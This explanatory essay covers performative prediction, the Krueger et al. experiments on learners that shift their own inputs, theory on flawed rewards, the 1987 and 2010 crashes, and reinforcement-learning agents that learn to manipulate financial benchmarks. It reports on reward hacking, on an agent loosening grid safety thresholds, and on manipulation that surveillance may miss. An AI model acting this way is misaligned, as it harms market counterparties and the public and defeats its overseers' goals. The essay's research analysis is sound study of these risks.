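Even a program that only makes forecasts can influence the outcomes it predicts if people act on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this effect and mentions stock prices as an example, since price forecasts lead to trades, which move prices. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with settings θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on data from D(θ).

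Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, using numbers chosen to fit their formula, that the chance of heads is 70% before anybody uses the model, and that each percentage point of the forecast above 50% adds a quarter of a point to that chance. A model fitted to the old data forecasts 70%. Once people use it, the actual chance becomes 75%, so the developers retrain the model to forecast 75%, which raises the chance again. Repeated retraining settles at about 76.7%, where the forecast matches the actual chance.

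Yet the model with the lowest average squared error forecasts 90%, which makes the actual chance 80%. The forecast is ten points too high, but a coin that lands heads 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that does so 76.7% of the time, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, where μ is the original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback, the three solutions are μ, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε).

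The first solution corresponds to learning from a recording. The second comes from repeated retraining, which adjusts to the model's influence without trying to use it. The third comes from optimising the result of that influence, as reinforcement learning does in a market that responds. Retraining isn't always safer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model find the model with the highest performative risk.

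*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. Researchers in the field want models that work well on the data the models themselves bring about, which assumes that accuracy on those data is the right goal. Under that assumption, steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict counts as success, but this leaves open whether anybody wanted that change.

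Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, apply the idea to whole markets. Their measure of feedback is

$$r = \frac{\phi \rho \beta}{\lambda'}$$

where φ is the share of institutions using AI, ρ is how alike their signals are, β is how strongly their predictions feed back into what they predict, and λ′ is price impact. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). If β is zero, similar signals make prices more volatile, but the model has no amplification of this kind. From American fund filings for 2013 to 2024, Meng and Chen estimate that feedback makes such losses 18% to 54% larger.

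That range depends heavily on β, which Meng and Chen infer from how long prices stay away from fundamental value. Prices could do that for many reasons, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that a causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions. The institutions in their mechanism also amplify the loss unwittingly, since none of them needs to gain from its being larger.

### Experiments on learners that shift their own inputs

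Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a learner will change its own data to improve its score. They call such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. It can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted. An incentive to cause a shift is *present* if doing so would raise the score, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. Changing the training method can *reveal* the incentive, though the learner may still fail to act on it. In the worked example, the incentive to sell is hidden because it exists in the real market but does not appear in the recorded prices used for training.

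Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In the second, a learner chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next by one point. The learner's objective is to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

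Ordinary learning methods almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often gave up immediate reward to improve later results. The reward hadn't changed and each learner's own updates were still short-sighted, but the copying favoured learners that were doing well because of what they had done earlier.

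Q-learning could go wrong even without copying. In 10 of 30 runs of the second test, it learned to cooperate most of the time. A Q-learner that experiments on only a tenth of its moves usually repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. It then credits the current move with the benefit of the previous one. The result depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers set the initial state to "cooperate" and planted one bad memory of defecting. Without this, the learner always defected. The experiment shows that a short time horizon doesn't rule out such failures, but not that they are common.

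The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in the topic and changed how likely those users were to return. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without copying. With copying, the learners became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among equally accurate learners, copying increased these changes above 60% accuracy and reduced them below it. Because the researchers built the service so that recommendations changed users, the experiment measures how much copying adds to the changes, not whether real news services cause them.

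They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefited later from its own action. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

### Whether investors select for the same behaviour

Investors move money from funds that lose to funds that profit, which resembles copying the best 20% over the worst. Krueger and colleagues didn't study funds, but their result suggests that a market could come to favour agents that enlarge shocks even if no single agent learned to do so. Some agents might sell heavily in a falling market because of an accident of training. If they make money, investors give them more, and their larger orders move prices further.

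The worked example shows a weakness in the analogy. Suppose a second fund holds the same side bet but sells nothing. When the first agent sells 10 units, the second fund earns $200 and the first only $100. Investors who compare results will give more money to the fund that waited. This resembles what happened when Krueger and colleagues moved learners around, because the benefit of an action went to somebody who hadn't borne the loss from it. Investors' choices are therefore likely to reward holding bets on a crash more reliably than helping to cause one. The selling fund comes out ahead only if few others hold the bet, or if its bet is much larger than theirs.

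Population-based training also copies a learner exactly, whereas money that flows into a fund may pay for new staff and a different strategy. A closer parallel is a firm that runs many versions of an agent, discards the losers and copies the winners. If the firm ranks the versions by live profit, it may select for those that profit by moving the market, even if it has turned off learning in every agent. A version gains nothing by moving the market if the firm ranks it on recorded prices, which its trades can't change.

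### Is this only an ordinary externality?

The $300 in the worked example is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory that pollutes a river for free has the same incentive, and the usual answer is to charge it for the damage. Human traders can also profit from price falls they help to cause. An economist might therefore see nothing new in the example and no need for a separate theory for AI.

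Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. They say this is an instance of a 1991 result about employees by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model, an agent gives an omitted quality the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's importance to the designer and λ is how far the agent follows its reward instead of the designer's wishes. A human trader who worries about ruining a pension fund or going to prison has a λ below 1, while an agent trained only on profit should have a λ very close to 1.

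Their theorem is about neglect, though. It fits a dealer's agent that stops supplying liquidity in a crisis because its reward doesn't cover that service. Effort in the model can't be negative, so the theorem doesn't describe an agent that spends $100 on sales to make prices fall.

Wang and Huang assume that an agent's tools can interact in pairs, so the number of things worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 give at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share that anybody checks shrinks towards zero. The harm in the worked example also comes from a pair, the sale and the bet. A supervisor who looks at only one of them finds either a trade that lost $100 or an ordinary bet.

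The comparison with the factory also fails because the factory's owner knows about the chimney, whereas the owner of a model-free agent may have only a record of orders and profits. A charge on the firm would still give it a reason to investigate, but to set the charge, somebody would have to calculate the damage, which requires knowing what the price would have been without the agent.

They would also have to decide which losses count. Whoever took the other side of the bet loses the $200 that the agent gains. If the charge covered that loss too, the agent's reward would become −4x² and it would sell nothing. Economists don't usually count a transfer of money as damage. For example, a farmer whose good harvest lowers the price of wheat owes the other farmers nothing. But a price fall that forces a fund to sell, or a bank to stop lending, can do damage beyond the transfer. A charge meant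 to correct the externality has to separate that damage from the transfer, which is difficult in a crash because they happen together.

### How often a flawed reward leads to disaster

Recent theory gives reasons to worry about flawed rewards but doesn't show that they usually lead to bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that even the smallest misspecification allows some catastrophic proxy, but notes that the proxy in its proof isn't a natural one and that the result doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar point about "hackable" rewards, those for which some policy scores higher than another while being worse by the true goal. The existence of such a pair doesn't establish whether the policy that training produces will be harmful, let alone catastrophic. *When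 Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that reward errors can also do damage without being exploited, because giving a middling reward to a bad output can stall learning near that output.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when to expect disaster from rewards that, like profit, depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from an agent very good at pursuing a fixed reward. Their example is an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a huge blackout more likely. Its designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but they couldn't list every such failure in advance.

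Marklund and colleagues calculate that a safe reward must carry at least D/p bits of information about what its designer wants. Here p is a fully informed agent's best chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as the safety threshold rises above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information.

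The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement may still be enormous. Their assumption still seems too pessimistic for many market harms. A regulator who knows that a sudden 20% fall is damaging can be fairly sure that a 21% fall is too, and a penalty on large falls would cover both.

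They also prove that a very crude reward can do some good if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The worked example is similar. The agent's profit minus others' losses, again ignoring the other side of the bet, is $25 at 2.5 units, zero at 5 and minus $200 at 10. A limit of 2.5 units would lead the agent to make the same sale as the charge did, but whoever set the limit would need to know the size of the bet and the damage from the fall.

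## Automatic selling in the crashes of 1987 and 2010

In October 1987 and on 6 May 2010, American institutions sold heavily through programs whose rules did not account for the effect of that selling on prices. The rules were fixed rather than learned through training, so nobody has to guess why the programs sold. Economists still disagree about how much the programs contributed to each crash.

### Insurance by selling

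*Portfolio insurance* was meant to give pension funds and other institutions most of the gains of a rising market while limiting their losses in a falling one. A put option gives the same protection, but the buyer has to pay for it in advance. Portfolio insurers copied the effect of a put by selling shares as prices fell and buying them back as prices rose. A former investigator of the crash concedes in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that selling low and buying high "seems stupid", but the resulting losses were supposed to be smaller than the price of a put.

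Here is a simplified version. A fund has $100 million and doesn't want to end up with less than $80 million. Its rule is to hold four times the difference in shares and the rest in cash, so it starts with $80 million of shares. The table shows what happens if the market falls by 10% and then by another 10%, in millions of dollars:

| | Shares | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
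| After a 10% fall | 72 | 20 | 92 |
| After selling 24 | 48 | 44 | 92 |
| After another 10% fall | 43.2 | 44 | 87.2 |
| After selling 14.4 | 28.8 | 58.4 | 87.2 |

Each sale leaves the fund with less at risk, so its value can approach $80 million without falling below it. If prices had returned to their starting level after the first sale, the fund would have had $97.3 million, and the missing $2.7 million would have been the cost of the insurance.

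Insurers used more complicated formulas from the mathematics of options, but these required sales of a similar size. A typical formula required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). This group, usually called the Brady task force, investigated the crash for President Reagan.

The rule depends on the fund being able to sell $24 million of shares at about the price that triggered the sale. The protection fails if prices drop too far before the fund can sell. In this example, a sudden fall of 25% takes the fund to exactly $80 million, and a larger fall takes it below that. Leading American shares fell 31% over the four trading days to 19 October 1987. If this fund had been unable to sell any of its original $80 million of shares over those days, it would have ended with $75.2 million.

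One fund of this size can usually find buyers. But suppose 600 funds, with $60 billion between them, follow the same rule. A 1% fall in prices makes each fund sell $2.4 million of shares, or $1.44 billion in all. If those sales lower prices by more than another 1%, each round of sales will be larger than the last, until the funds have sold much of their stock. The risk depends on how many others have bought the same insurance, but the formula doesn't include that number.

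By the autumn of 1987, portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, having more than quadrupled the total that year. Their insurance had also helped push the market up. The Brady task force found that insured pension funds typically put more money into shares as prices rose, because they believed they could sell quickly.

### October 1987

On Wednesday 14 October the American government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax benefits for financing corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and the formulas began to require sales. Insurers mostly sold *index futures*, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were faster and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Their selling made the futures cheap compared with the shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps,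 bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall from the futures exchange in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. On the lowest estimate of insured assets, the formulas had required $12 billion of sales by then, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one insurer told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday, which the Brady task force calls an extreme case.

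Other traders could tell that the insurers had fallen behind on their selling and could work out what they still had to sell. Some sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply once the insurers had pushed prices down. Hall's imaginary trader Flo makes money in much the same way, but these sellers were people at hedge funds, investment banks and even a few pension funds.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 508 points, or 22.6%. Insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of that day's futures volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of actual shares. Sell orders for one client's shares went to New York in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies the client as a General Motors fund and its insurer as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors,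 and reports that one floor trader remembered orders arriving "like it would never stop".

The insurers still sold only a small fraction of what their formulas required. People carried out the trades, and some were slow, lacked authority to sell shares directly, or could not find buyers. The shortfall probably reduced selling that day, but the backlog also gave other traders a reason to sell ahead of it. The Brady task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". There had always been enough buyers in ordinary times, so insurers had chosen a strategy that needed far more than the market could supply.

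### Whether insurance caused the crash

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, doubted that portfolio insurers and arbitrageurs had driven each other to sell in a downward spiral. Its final report on the crash (CFTC, 1988) argued that this "cascade theory" relied on assumptions that might not match how people really traded. The CFTC thought the theory explained at most a brief realignment between futures and shares, which was a result rather than a cause of investors changing their view of what shares were worth.

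Several facts support the doubters. Insurers sold a little under $6 billion of the about $41 billion in shares and futures traded on the Monday. Large mutual funds sold more shares in New York than insurers did. Shares had also become very expensive relative to profits that summer, while interest rates were rising. London's main index was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. However, a storm had kept London closed on Friday, so part of that fall was a late response to New York's fall that day.

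The insurers' share of trading is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large part of any day's volume comes from market makers and arbitrageurs who buy shares and soon resell them. Their trading doesn't add to the number of shares that other investors must absorb. An insurer has to sell whatever the price, so prices have to fall far enough to attract buyers who will keep the shares.

Tuesday provided something close to an experiment on the insurers' effect. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended trading in index futures, which cut off most of the insurers. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the insurers' absence wasn't the only possible reason for the rise, because the suspension also hid a very low futures price that had been frightening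 buyers of shares, and companies were announcing plans to buy back their own stock.

The Dow rose 102 points on Tuesday, regaining about a fifth of Monday's loss. A fall caused only by forced selling should reverse more fully once the selling stops. Portfolio insurers were still selling, so the small recovery is not conclusive, but it suggests that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth. The Brady task force traced the start of the fall to the trade figures and the tax bill, and blamed portfolio insurance for what came next. Its evidence about insurance seems stronger than the CFTC's objection.

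### The sell order of 6 May 2010

The crash of 2010 began and ended within an afternoon. Shares were already falling because of the debt crisis in Europe when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The official report, by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), doesn't name the seller, but other accounts identify it as Waddell & Reed, based in Kansas.

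The company used a program that aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which prints an edited version of the report's summary, adds a telling comparison. On an earlier occasion the same seller had combined manual orders with several programs that allowed for price and time as well as volume, and took more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts. This time it took about 20 minutes. The official account runs as follows:

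| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
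| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady, and the E-mini soon begins to recover. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |

Some individual shares were still falling as the E-mini recovered. Many dealers' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too fast, and the dealers had to decide whether to restart them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

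### How volume came to mislead the program

A volume target is a sensible way to sell a large position on most days. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, there are probably plenty of buyers, and selling another 9,000 shouldn't move the price much. A seller who wants a good price can therefore use volume to estimate liquidity. On 6 May, volume became a poor guide to liquidity because traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in those 15 seconds, but bought only about 200 net from everyone else. The 27,000 contracts added about 2,430 to what the program would try to sell over the next minute.

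The program also added to the volume it was measuring, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If each of those 900 changes hands five times within that minute, they create 4,500 contracts of volume, and the program sells 405 more the minute after because of them. If each changed hands twelve times, the program would sell more every minute than in the one before, even if no other contracts were traded.

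Other common signs of liquidity were no more reliable. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said that offers to buy close to the current price had been stable for most of the day, and the spread stayed narrow even as prices fell. But further from the current price, buyers were leaving. Total offers to buy, across all prices, fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m., and to about 1,000 a few minutes later.

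The exchange that runs the E-mini market, CME Group (2010), did not accept that the order was to blame. It pointed out that the order was a genuine hedge, made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and came to less than 9% of volume while the program was running. The last figure proves very little, because the program was built to stay near 9% whether the market was calm or collapsing.

A better test is to compare the order with how much lasting buyers bought. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors reducing their positions sold over 80,000 contracts on balance, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. The program had sold about 35,000 by then. Without those sales, the two sides would have been close to even if everybody else had traded the same way. They probably wouldn't have, since some buyers bought because the price had fallen, but the comparison still shows that the order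 was large relative to demand from lasting buyers.

### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded constantly but held very little at the end of each day. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, roughly a twentieth of the sell order, so it could not have absorbed the order and could only have passed it along.

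Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how the fast traders' holdings rose and fell with the price, second by second. They found no significant change in this pattern while prices were collapsing, but they did find one among ordinary market makers, who trade in the same way but less often. The fast traders seem to have traded as they did every day, which included selling soon after buying. They also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of all selling to existing bids, but 55% of such selling just before the best bid dropped.

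So the crash could happen without anyone reacting unusually to the falling price. A habit that does little harm when thousands of investors are waiting to buy can push the price down when those buyers are missing. Berman reported that high-frequency traders in the market for individual shares did not start the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades, so they couldn't check whether the fast traders withdrew offers that nobody had yet accepted. Their paper also doesn't give the official account much independent support, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the paper and the researchers had worked for the CFTC.

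### A broken link between markets

Investors can also trade the S&P 500 through a fund called SPY, whose shares are worth almost exactly the same as a matching amount of E-mini contracts. If one becomes cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell the other. A large seller of E-mini contracts can therefore draw on buyers in both markets while trading in only one.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue, on evidence they call "suggestive", that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY markets failed just before the crash and made it possible. At the worst moment, traders could buy E-mini contracts for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY, but arbitrageurs were not closing the gap, which left the seller with only the buyers in the E-mini market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the seller as a victim and estimates that it lost between $98.6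 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply. He adds that nobody yet understands the true cause of the crash.

According to the official account, arbitrageurs kept trading until the pause, and their sales of SPY and other shares spread the fall. That part of the account rests on interviews with the arbitrage firms, so trading records should carry more weight where the two conflict. But a breakdown in arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY would not excuse the selling program, because a seller that paid attention to price would have stopped, or moved to SPY, once the E-mini was 1% too cheap. Yueshen's estimate of the loss from ignoring price is large, at between 2.4% and 5.6% of the order.

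It is unclear why the link might have failed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) noticed in *The Flash Crash* that public reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at almost the moment the crash began, and that prices started to recover soon after the delay reached 90 seconds. Traders who no longer trusted the prices on their screens would have had good reason to stop trading. But the frantic trading may equally have caused the delay, and Berman found that most firms supplying liquidity took their prices directly from the exchanges.

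### The dispute over Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who had worked from London. He used a modified version of commercial software to place large orders to sell E-mini contracts, then cancelled them before anybody could accept. This is called *spoofing*, and it works if other traders mistake the orders for real supply and lower their prices. Fortune (2016) reported that on 6 May he had about $200 million of such orders in the market, more than a fifth of all orders in the period.

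Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a parallel civil case he admitted manipulating the E-mini price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC (2016). The CFTC said in its order that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which regulators had linked to the sudden loss of liquidity that day.

Aldrich and colleagues had already tested that claim. Their data contain every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini order book. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell did build up, but only at prices well above the market, which fits what Sarao was accused of. Across a range of days, however, they found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later price changes. They conclude that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he couldn't have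 foreseen it even if they did. They attribute the crash to a nervous market and a very large, badly executed order, which is close to the official explanation of 2010.

They can't rule him out completely. Some trading programs may have withdrawn because of those distant orders, and no outsider has seen those programs' rules. But the same could be true of many other orders placed that afternoon.

The guilty plea doesn't contradict any of this, because Sarao admitted moving the price, not causing the crash. The smallest possible change in the E-mini price is worth $12.50 a contract, so a spoofer who trades 1,000 contracts makes $12,500 from a single step, whereas the price fell more than 200 steps in the crash. Sarao also had strong reasons to plead guilty, since the original 22 charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention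 after he helped the government catch other spoofers. By then even the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

### Who stood to gain

Sarao wanted prices to fall slightly and briefly, but the large automatic sellers in both crashes had no such motive and amplified the falls unwittingly. The insured pension funds still owned shares as prices fell, so every further fall cost them money. Waddell & Reed's order hedged only part of an investment portfolio that CME Group puts at $75 billion. As long as more than $4.1 billion of the portfolio was in shares, the company lost more from a general fall than the hedge could earn.

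Neither program could have developed a preference for crashes, because neither changed its rules in response to its results. If Waddell & Reed had used a learning program, it might have done less harm. Had the program been rewarded for the price it got for the contracts, its sales on 6 May would have scored very badly, and training would have made it less likely to sell that way again. In that case, rewarding the program for the sale price would have protected the market better than rewarding it for keeping up with volume.

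If the people who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 made money, a learning agent that made the same trades would have received a high reward for selling into a falling market.

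## An agent that learned to move a benchmark, and the Jane Street case

The traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 relied on the insurers having to sell. A trader with contracts tied to a *benchmark* can profit without a forced seller. A benchmark is a published number, such as a share index or an average interest rate, that determines who pays whom under a contract. If it is calculated from prices in a market where the trader also buys and sells, the trader can push those prices and may gain more on the contracts than they lose on the trades.

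Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, give the example of LIBOR, a benchmark that estimated what banks paid to borrow from one another and supported more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks supplied the figures themselves, so a bank could shift LIBOR by reporting a false one. Since 2012 courts have convicted several parties of manipulating it. Reformers wanted benchmarks based on actual trades, which are harder to move because a manipulator has to trade at bad prices. Shearer and colleagues built a simulated market to see whether manipulating this kind of benchmark could still be profitable.

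### The simulated market

Ten ordinary traders and one possible manipulator trade a single asset through an order book. Random shocks move the asset's underlying value, and at each of 10,000 steps it also moves 5% of the way back to its average of 100,000. A trader arrives about once every 200 steps, cancels its old order, gets an inexact reading of the value and offers to buy or sell one unit. Nobody can own more than ten units or be short more than ten.

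Each trader also places a private value on holding more or less of the asset. It adds this to its estimate of the final value, then sets a price that would earn it a random profit margin of up to 1,000. If an offer already in the order book would give it a large enough part of that margin, it accepts. Economists call such traders *zero-intelligence* because they don't plan or learn, although the ones here estimate the value quite sensibly.

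The benchmark is the *volume-weighted average price* of all trades in the run, which counts each price in proportion to the number of units traded at it. Every trade here is for one unit, so the benchmark is the plain average. The manipulator's total gain is

$$V_{\text{trading}} + \psi\beta$$

where β is the benchmark and ψ is the manipulator's holding of contracts, either 40 or −40. With 40 it gains from a higher benchmark, and with −40 from a lower one.

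In this version the manipulator follows a fixed rule. It prices an order as an ordinary trader would, then shifts the price by a set amount in the direction that helps its contracts. It can choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, with 0 as the baseline.

Ordinary traders might change their behaviour once a manipulator appears, so Shearer and colleagues let them choose among five levels of readiness to accept an existing offer. They ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they tested and looked for equilibria, in which no trader could gain by switching alone. To keep the work manageable, they approximated the game of eleven traders with a game of four. They repeated this in three markets, with different sizes of shock and different accuracy of readings, and for both directions of manipulation. In every case they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator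 chose a shift of 2,500. Compared with the baseline, the results were:

| Who | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Manipulator, on its trades | Earns less |
| Manipulator, on its contracts | Gains more than it gives up on its trades |
| The ten ordinary traders together | Gain |
| Whoever holds the other side of the contracts | Loses what the manipulator gains on them |

The ordinary traders gain because the manipulator overpays them or sells to them too cheaply. As a group, they have no reason to avoid the manipulator, and presumably none to report it.

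Manipulation raises the combined gains of everyone in the simulation only because whoever holds the other side of the contracts isn't included. Once that party's loss is counted, the contract payoffs cancel out and only the gains from trading remain. Those gains fall because some units end up with traders who value them less. The total still leaves out wider damage, such as when a bank relies on the false benchmark and may lend at rates that don't reflect the risk.

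### From a fixed rule to a learned strategy

The designers of the fixed rule chose which way the manipulator would push the benchmark, so it only had to choose how hard. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network stores what the agent has learned, to generate strategies. The market again had one trader with outside holdings tied to the benchmark and many zero-intelligence traders with none.

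Across the two kinds of strategy, Shearer and Rauterberg report the same pattern of gains and losses as before. Like the Q-learning agent in the earlier example, a trading agent can learn such a strategy without any concept of manipulation.

No outside event starts the price move, so the agent causes it rather than amplifying it. But a shifted average is much milder than a crash, and the simulation doesn't test whether the same training would produce a crash.

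### What made the strategy learnable

The number of contracts matters a great deal. Suppose N trades determine the benchmark, and the manipulator holds C contracts and makes n of those trades at prices worse for it by d. If the other trades stay the same, the benchmark moves by nd/N and the manipulator's profit is

$$nd\left(\frac{C}{N} - 1\right)$$

which is positive only if there are more contracts than trades. With 40 contracts and 25 trades, five of them at prices 2,000 worse, the benchmark moves by 400. The contracts gain 16,000, the trades cost 10,000 and the manipulator keeps 6,000. With 50 trades instead of 25, the contracts gain only 8,000 and the manipulator loses 2,000. The simulation is more complicated, because the manipulator's orders also change which trades take place. But it has a similar imbalance, since the manipulator has 40 contracts and can never hold more than ten units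 of the asset.

The agent also has to train in a market that responds to its trades, because recorded prices wouldn't show its effect on the benchmark. Developers already use simulators of such markets for ordinary purposes. In *Right Place, Right Time*, Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in one to carry out large orders while keeping its market impact and costs low. If such an agent also held contracts whose value depended on the price, the same kind of training could reward it for increasing its impact.

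The reward has to cover both the trades and the contracts. If a firm trained one agent on shares and another on options, and rewarded each only for its own profit, the first would learn to avoid losing trades. Finally, the contracts settle at the end of every run, so the agent finds out each time whether its strategy made money, while Hall's Flo would have to wait for a crash.

### Whether it would work in a real market

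The simulation is realistic in that real markets often have the necessary imbalance. Zhang (2019) observes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it.

It makes other things too easy. The manipulator starts with its 40 contracts, whereas a real trader must get them from somebody, who will charge more if they suspect manipulation. The market is also thin, and moving prices in a busy one takes much more money. That cost probably rules out small traders, but not a firm with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend.

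The choice of benchmark doesn't explain the manipulator's success. Duffie and Dworczak (2018), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, show that the volume-weighted average is the best linear unbiased benchmark if its administrator can't detect traders who split one trade into several. Splitting gains nothing under this average because the pieces carry the same total weight as the whole. *Optimal Benchmark Design* (2025) recommends a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest prices, when a manipulator pays a fixed cost to distort a price plus a cost that rises with the size of the distortion. Trimming might remove trades at extreme prices, but an agent could respond by distorting more trades by smaller amounts.

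The simulation has no surveillance, and it isn't obvious that surveillance would catch the agent. The amount traders value the asset for private reasons varies with a standard deviation of about 2,200, so an order shifted by 2,500 could come from somebody who wants the asset badly. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* makes a similar point about real markets, where heavy trading while a benchmark is being set can look identical to routine hedging. An airline that has to buy fuel may trade just as heavily to protect itself against price changes. A supervisor who can see all of a trader's positions can check whether the trader has a need like this to hedge, but checking is harder if the contracts trade somewhere the supervisor can't see.

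The effect of competition is harder to judge, because the simulated traders estimate value from their own readings and never from the prices of recent trades. They also expect the value to return to its average so quickly that a surprise 100 steps before the end changes their estimate of the final value by less than 1% of the surprise. So they neither mistake the manipulator's prices for news nor work out what it is doing. In a real market, traders who took its high bids for good news would help it by bidding more themselves, while traders who recognized the manipulation would sell it as much as they could, and it would have to buy more to keep the price up.

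Wright and Wellman (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, offer some support for using such simple traders. Agents trained by reinforcement learning beat well-tuned zero-intelligence traders, but not by much. The finding concerns profit from ordinary trading, though, and a trader can be good at that without being able to recognise a manipulator.

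Other learning agents could also make it harder for an agent to learn that its own purchases move a benchmark. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) finds that when many AI traders learn in the same market, their experiments add noise to prices, which makes it harder for each of them to tell which trades made money and lowers their profits. Holding more contracts wouldn't make the agent's effect on the benchmark easier to detect, because it would magnify the noise as well.

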